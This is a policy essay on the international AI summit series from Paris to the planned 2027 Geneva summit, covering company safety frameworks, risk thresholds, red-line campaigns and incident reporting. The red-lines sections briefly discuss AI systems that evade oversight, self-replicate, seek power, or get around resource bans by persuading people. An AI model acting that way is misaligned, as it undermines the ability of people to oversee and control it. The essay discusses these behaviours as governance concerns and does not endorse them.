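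If governments had discussed the frameworks in Paris, they could have asked the six companies whose frameworks were missing to provide them, and asked the others to replace vague thresholds with testable ones. CSIS reports that none of the companies presented its framework at the summit and that they used the stage to show new products. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that presentations on the frameworks took place in hotels around the city, hurriedly arranged by participating organisations.

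This history makes the two gaps worse than TFS's score suggests. Governments had set work on thresholds and the company commitments for Paris and then did not take it up, which is more serious than passing over a good idea, such as an education programme that nobody funds.

### Rival verdicts

Critics who care most about severe risks thought Paris had abandoned the purpose of the series. Stuart Russell, commenting on a leaked draft that Transformer describes as identical to the final text, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had "not so much deprioritised as excised" discussion of risk. The summits' earlier achievements support this view of their purpose. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), an analysis written before Paris, lists the first international declaration on advanced AI safety,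 the company commitments, the scientific report and the safety institutes, and recommends that governance of advanced AI remain a core focus.

"Abandonment" is accurate for the Paris Statement, which no longer named any severe risks, but too strong for what happened around the summit. Companies published frameworks because Paris was the deadline. France set up a national institute for evaluating AI, and China announced its own safety association, although Wildeford points out that both were mainly groupings of existing bodies with little new capacity.

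TFS does not disagree with these critics about thresholds. Wildeford wrote that Paris had not taken "even a single step" towards overseeing companies' commitments, and thanked Caroline Jeanmaire of TFS for contributing analysis to the article. TFS's verdict is milder because it covers more subjects, including an energy leaderboard that has no bearing on Russell's question of whether governments had acted on catastrophic risk.

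In their Oxford commentary, Tasioulas and colleagues took nearly the opposite position. They welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats and preferred the Paris Statement's attention to sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and work. But they still judged the summit a missed opportunity because the leading democracies failed to agree on a common approach to regulation.

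Their account of the earlier summits has a problem, because the word "existential" does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration or in any of the three Seoul government texts. Governments wrote in those texts about cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that evade oversight, and a reader can take all of these risks seriously while thinking human extinction far-fetched. Dropping them gives up a lot for a change of rhetoric. The same point counts against Anne Bouverot's dismissal of existential risk as science fiction.

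The agenda Oxford preferred did not do especially well either. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Pascale Davies in *'Devoid of any meaning'* that the declaration did not adequately address real-world harms. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique said that on fundamental rights the "signatories just committed to talking more", though she was more positive about the energy observatory. Kak and Myers West, who attended as delegates, warned in *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* that talk of an AI arms race was about to eclipse the public-interest vision the summit was supposed to promote.

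TFS's score differs from the Oxford verdict in two ways. TFS counts the missing thresholds as a failure, whereas Tasioulas and colleagues were glad to see the focus on safety recede. They were most troubled by the American and British refusals to sign the statement, which hardly affect TFS's score because it is based on deliverables such as a network of observatories.

Critics often call AI summits a "missed opportunity", but their complaints can be incompatible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the phrase about Paris because he wanted more urgency about advanced AI. More than 100 trade unions and civil society organisations had called Bletchley a missed opportunity, Computer Weekly reported, because they thought it had focused on speculative future risks, excluded workers and neglected existing harms.

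That complaint about Bletchley is part of the French case for a wider agenda, which Pouget (2024) explained seven months before Paris in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*. A French government commission, led by the person who went on to organise the summit, had largely dismissed frontier risks as hype. It suspected that talk of these risks served to justify barriers protecting the dominant companies, most of them American. It was more worried about concentrated power, disruption of work and the loss of languages and cultures. France wanted open models and more room for countries outside the leading group. Vance made a similar argument about barriers to entry, but he wanted to preserve the American lead that the French hoped to reduce.

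eTrade for all called the Paris summit a success that had brought clarity to the debate and marked a needed shift from Bletchley's focus on risk. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) praised its broader ambitions but criticized the absence of any substantial commitment on safety. The summit was more inclusive. CSIS puts attendance at more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, compared with a cap of 100 at Bletchley, and seven African countries signed in Paris, up from three.

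Governments could have kept the severe risks on the wider agenda. The Seoul organisers had already taken "safety" out of the summit's name and added innovation and inclusivity as equal priorities. Ministers there covered low-power chips, help for small firms and digital literacy in the same document as their plans for thresholds for severe risks. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which referred to catastrophic harm, so France did not need to remove the severe risks to bring China back. A larger meeting makes agreement harder, and the new American administration would have made strong language on safety harder still. But France could have put the thresholds in a side declaration for willing countries, as it did with its public-interest platform.

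Pouget had advised France to offer its own approach to AI's risks instead of simply rejecting the British and American one. The signatories in Paris named market concentration and linguistic diversity as concerns, but agreed on few concrete measures for either. TFS credited the hosts for the parts of their agenda they turned into deliverables, but did not accept their view that thresholds could be left out.

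## The recommendations for later summits and what has become of them

On 2 April 2025, less than five weeks after the assessment, TFS and Renaissance Numérique published a list of requests for the next host, India. Jeanmaire and colleagues based the five requests on their survey of 44 civil society organisations. Thresholds, corporate accountability and civil society all appear on the list, but education does not. The publication names the tasks without saying who should do them. The most natural division of labour would be this:

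| Request | Who would have to act | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Technical working groups to define red lines and risk thresholds | Governments appoint the experts and respond to their proposals | Look for a named test and a result that counts as failure |
| A mechanism to verify that earlier safety commitments have been kept | The host, or a body it chooses; companies supply the evidence | Compare the published findings with each company's framework |
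| Standard methods for independent verification across borders | AI safety institutes and standards bodies | Have two institutes test the same model and compare results |
| Crisis protocols with clear points for intervention | Governments and developers | Run joint exercises and review real incidents |
| Transparent participation by civil society | The host | Read the selection rules and see which proposals the host took up |

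Crisis protocols were not among the gaps TFS had named in Paris. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in the publication that governments need updated response plans and the legal power to intervene. A summit could help with the plans, but a government's own legislature has to grant it the power to order a company to switch off a dangerous model.

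The organisations surveyed also ranked regular high-level summits last of the ten priorities, with 3.16 points, an awkward result for anyone making recommendations to a summit host. Jeanmaire and colleagues sent similar requests to other bodies. They wanted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to mandate independent audits and protect whistleblowers, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to expand its monitoring of AI incidents.

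### From thresholds to red lines

In September 2025, TFS, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and other organisers launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urges governments to reach an international agreement, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the call at a high-level UN meeting, according to its press release (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025).

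More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, signed as an organisation. METR lists it among the companies that promised a safety framework in Seoul but have not published one.

The campaign gives examples of such prohibitions, including a ban on delegating the launch of nuclear weapons to AI, a principle that the United States and China already accept. But it endorses no particular red lines and leaves their definition to later talks between scientists and diplomats. This probably helped it collect signatures, and it also means the signatories may disagree about what to prohibit.

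An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, describes how to define a red line. Experts first describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then work through cases to narrow the grey area between them. A ban on unauthorised self-replication suits this method because a tester can observe whether a system has copied itself. "Power-seeking" is harder to define because a model may request more computing power only to finish its user's task.

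Once the definition is settled, developers would have to prove before release that their systems will not cross the line. The article concedes that "probably they cannot" for many systems based on large language models. Developers can't fully explain why a model produces a given output, and people keep finding prompts that defeat its safeguards.

Taken literally, the rule would keep many current models off the market. The article accepts this and compares AI to nuclear power, where operators must show an extremely low probability of failure even if they don't yet know how to build a plant that reliable. This is consistent, but governments would find it very hard to apply to products already in wide use. They would more likely accept weaker proof, such as a low failure rate in independent tests, which would turn the red line back into a threshold.

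TFS discussed these problems with 76 experts from 16 countries at a closed session in London on 4 December 2025, part of its annual Athens Roundtable. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports the ideas that gathered notable support, though not necessarily full consensus. To prevent loss of control, participants suggested banning models from updating their own weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) in real time, and denying them access to large financial or cloud computing services. They also noted that companies already use AI to improve AI, so any limit on self-improvement would be somewhat arbitrary, and that a capable model might get around a ban on resources by persuading a person to acquire them.

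Participants reached a strong consensus that independent third parties should be required to evaluate models before release. They also supported cryptographic commitments, which would let a developer publish a tamper-proof record of a model's capabilities and constraints before deployment. An auditor could then detect later changes to the record, but not whether it was false from the start.

A more ambitious proposal was a market for oversight, in which governments would set the acceptable level of risk and license private organisations to certify models against it, much as UL Solutions certifies the safety of products. A developer whose model failed could lose its operating licence. Developers might seek out a lenient certifier, so governments would need to check the certifiers as well.

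The London participants broadly preferred working through procurement rules, financing conditions, sector regulation and model laws to waiting for an ambitious treaty. This is realistic, but it fits poorly with the Global Call, which TFS had launched only ten weeks earlier. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* describes a much larger enforcement system, with a binding treaty, national regulators and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. By early December 2026, with less than four weeks left in the year, governments had announced no such agreement. The G20 summit in Miami, the last meeting on the participants' list for the year, is due on 14 and 15 December.

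TFS now pairs red lines with incident reporting. *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), The Future Society's summary of the whole roundtable, calls for common reporting frameworks, secure channels for sharing information and early warning protocols. TFS published the results of a second closed session on these measures as *Serious AI Incident Prevention and Preparedness* (2026). Incidents and near-misses would show that a system was approaching a red line, or that governments needed a new one. This may be the most practical part of the programme, since governments that disagree about forecasts can still agree to record what has already gone wrong.

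### The New Delhi summit

Jeanmaire and colleagues expected the Indian summit in November 2025, but it took place in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, under the name AI Impact Summit. It was the first in the series to be held in the Global South and was far larger than the Paris summit. Diplomacy Beyond's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* reports more than 35,000 registered participants, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Taking stock* reports 600,000 attendees.

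The Future of Privacy Forum counted 92 signatories to the declaration. Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) had earlier counted 89 countries and organisations. Takshashila, an Indian think tank, thought that getting so many parties to agree had made the declaration's seven pillars "broad and generic". The host's own plans were more specific. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reports that India's government announced eight AI models meant to cover all 22 of the country's recognised languages.

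On thresholds, the closest match to TFS's request was a working group on Safe and Trusted AI, one of seven that prepared the summit. The declaration set no thresholds. AI developers made voluntary pledges to share aggregated data about how people use their systems and to test models in more languages. Testing in more languages could improve safety, because safeguards that work in English may fail in Hindi or Tamil. But neither pledge requires a company to stop at any level of risk, or lets anyone check whether the promises made in Seoul have been kept.

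The treatment of civil society drew the sharpest criticism. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, credit the summit with a less Western-centred agenda but report complaints about corporate capture and the "physical exclusion of civil society". The summit admitted hundreds of thousands of people, but independent organisations evidently had little influence over it.

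Education received more attention than in Paris, mostly as skills for work. One of the seven working groups dealt with human capital. Session notes from Goa's Directorate of Higher Education describe a leadership dialogue that stressed problem-solving and ethical judgement over routine skills. These are close to the critical thinking that the consultation's experts had wanted people to learn, but the dialogue did not commit anyone to teaching them.

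### Progress by other routes

Laws in some jurisdictions have narrowed the gap on thresholds. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter must define levels of risk and decide in advance which are acceptable. The Future Society notes that the Act and the code require these developers to meet the "state of the art" in safety and security, and argues that experts outside the companies should help advance that standard. If regulators agree, the requirements will become stricter as methods improve. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains their thresholds for catastrophic risk.

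In both places, though, developers still largely choose their own thresholds. CFG and TFS had wanted international thresholds so that a company could not apply a looser standard than its competitors, but little has changed on that point since Paris.

Corporate accountability has improved the most. A company that ignored its Seoul commitments risked only embarrassment. Under SB 53, large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and they can face civil penalties if they don't follow their own published frameworks. The law also includes whistleblower protections, which the 44 organisations had ranked fourth among their priorities. In Europe, the Commission can fine developers that break the AI Act.

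Participants in the London session, held after California passed its law, likewise suggested that regulators measure whether companies keep to their own safety policies. But a company can weaken its policy and then comply with the weaker version, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that several companies have already softened their pledges. The consultation's experts had asked for a report card covering all the companies, and no summit has produced one.

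For civil society, the most important new forum is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, by the UN information centre UNRIC, lists companies, researchers, technical experts and civil society among the participants. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in Geneva that "machines can inform, but humans must decide, and answer". DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) had earlier described the Dialogue as the test of whether New Delhi's principles would become enforceable global standards. That was a lot to expect, because the Dialogue can't impose rules on anyone.

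Five coalitions of civil society groups responded jointly in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which recommends ways to make future dialogues more inclusive and effective. The Dialogue is also more predictable than the summits, because governments scheduled its first two meetings in advance through a UN resolution. The second is set for New York in May 2027.

None of this does much for ordinary citizens, whose votes had given the Paris consultation much of its weight. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes a permanent connection between local deliberations and global forums. This would give citizens a regular channel, whereas the Make.org vote was held once, for a single summit. The channel's influence would still depend on whether governments had to respond to what citizens told them.

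The gap in education has narrowed least. Neither the European code nor the Californian law concerns teaching, and New Delhi's discussion of skills falls well short of a global initiative on education and critical thinking.

### Proposals to repair the series

TFS has mostly proposed tasks for the summits and for existing international bodies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published its analysis of the summit series before Paris, wants to give the series itself a more permanent structure. The two approaches are compatible, and the initiative's director, Robert Trager, signed the Global Call.

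The events between the Seoul and Paris summits are a good argument for a permanent secretariat. Ministers planned to work on threshold proposals, but then the host changed and the plan disappeared from the agenda. A secretariat could at least have asked for the proposals and raised the question with the next host. It could not have made governments agree on an answer, and they would first have had to agree on the secretariat's powers.

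The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections and Recommendations* proposes more modest steps. It recommends that each summit evaluate progress on past commitments, and that governments clarify how they choose future hosts, coordinate agendas and let others participate. Partnership on AI plans to track commitments itself, which takes even less effort and doesn't require governments to agree on anything. After Paris, it had also asked for a roadmap explaining what role future summits would play. After New Delhi, it published *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit*. AI assurance means checking that systems do what their developers claim.

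A tracker would have revealed the missing thresholds and frameworks early. But an outside tracker depends on what companies publish, so a company that publishes little can be hard to assess. The independent verification TFS demands would address this problem more directly, because verifiers would examine the systems themselves. It would also require much more from governments, which would have to secure access to the models and decide what happens when one fails.

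The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, doubts that the summits are worth repairing. In *Reframing Impact*, published before the New Delhi summit, it asks whether civil society should "even engage". It argues that legitimising voluntary regimes can create an "illusion of progress while leaving companies to continue business as usual". It also objects that the formal commitments cover a narrow range of future risks from the most advanced systems and contain much less on present harms to workers, competition and children.

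The record since Seoul partly supports AI Now's position. Companies got publicity when they signed, most did not fully keep their promises on time, and governments did nothing about it in Paris. An organisation with three employees may reasonably spend its year on legislation instead.

But voluntary pledges have not always replaced law. California and the EU now require much the same kind of safety framework that companies first promised in Seoul. It's unclear whether the pledges helped these rules pass, but they made it awkward for a company to argue that writing such a framework was impossible. The Seoul commitments also had a deadline and were specific enough for The Midas Project to name the companies that had missed it. New Delhi's broad pillars are much harder to track, so AI Now's criticism applies more strongly to them.

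The complaint about narrowness is harder for TFS to answer, because thresholds for biological weapons or loss of control would not protect a worker whose employer monitors them with AI. TFS has widened its agenda somewhat. The red lines participants discussed in London also covered child safety, large-scale manipulation, political surveillance and the use of AI to decide criminal sentences.

### The Geneva summit of 2027

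Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published on 14 August, gives two priorities: to seize the opportunities of AI for prosperity and progress for all, and to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist and former head of the research centre CERN, as its delegate for the summit.

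The second priority could include thresholds and accountability but doesn't commit to either. The word "use" is also narrow, since thresholds apply to what a developer builds and releases, often before anyone outside the company has used it. According to CyberPeace's *India’s Technological Conscience in the Wake of AI Impact Summit, 2026*, Swiss president Guy Parmelin has described the summit as mainly about international law and good governance, so that powerful nations alone do not decide AI's future.

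The Swiss government asked ICT4Peace, a Geneva foundation, to organise a workshop in Zurich to prepare for the 2027 Geneva summit. ICT4Peace (2026) reports that 40 people from government, business, academia and civil society discussed objectives and "possible concrete outcomes". Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* says that attendance was by invitation, but that the organisers also held an open call for written submissions and sent the government a report on the workshop and the submissions. This let outsiders contribute more than a year before the summit, much earlier than the French consultation did.

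The Geneva summit will be held alongside the UN telecommunications agency's AI for Good summit and the third PAIRS, a symposium on public participation in AI, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. The second UN Global Dialogue meets in New York the month before. Governments that want threshold proposals in Geneva could discuss a draft in New York first, though they would have to start writing it soon.
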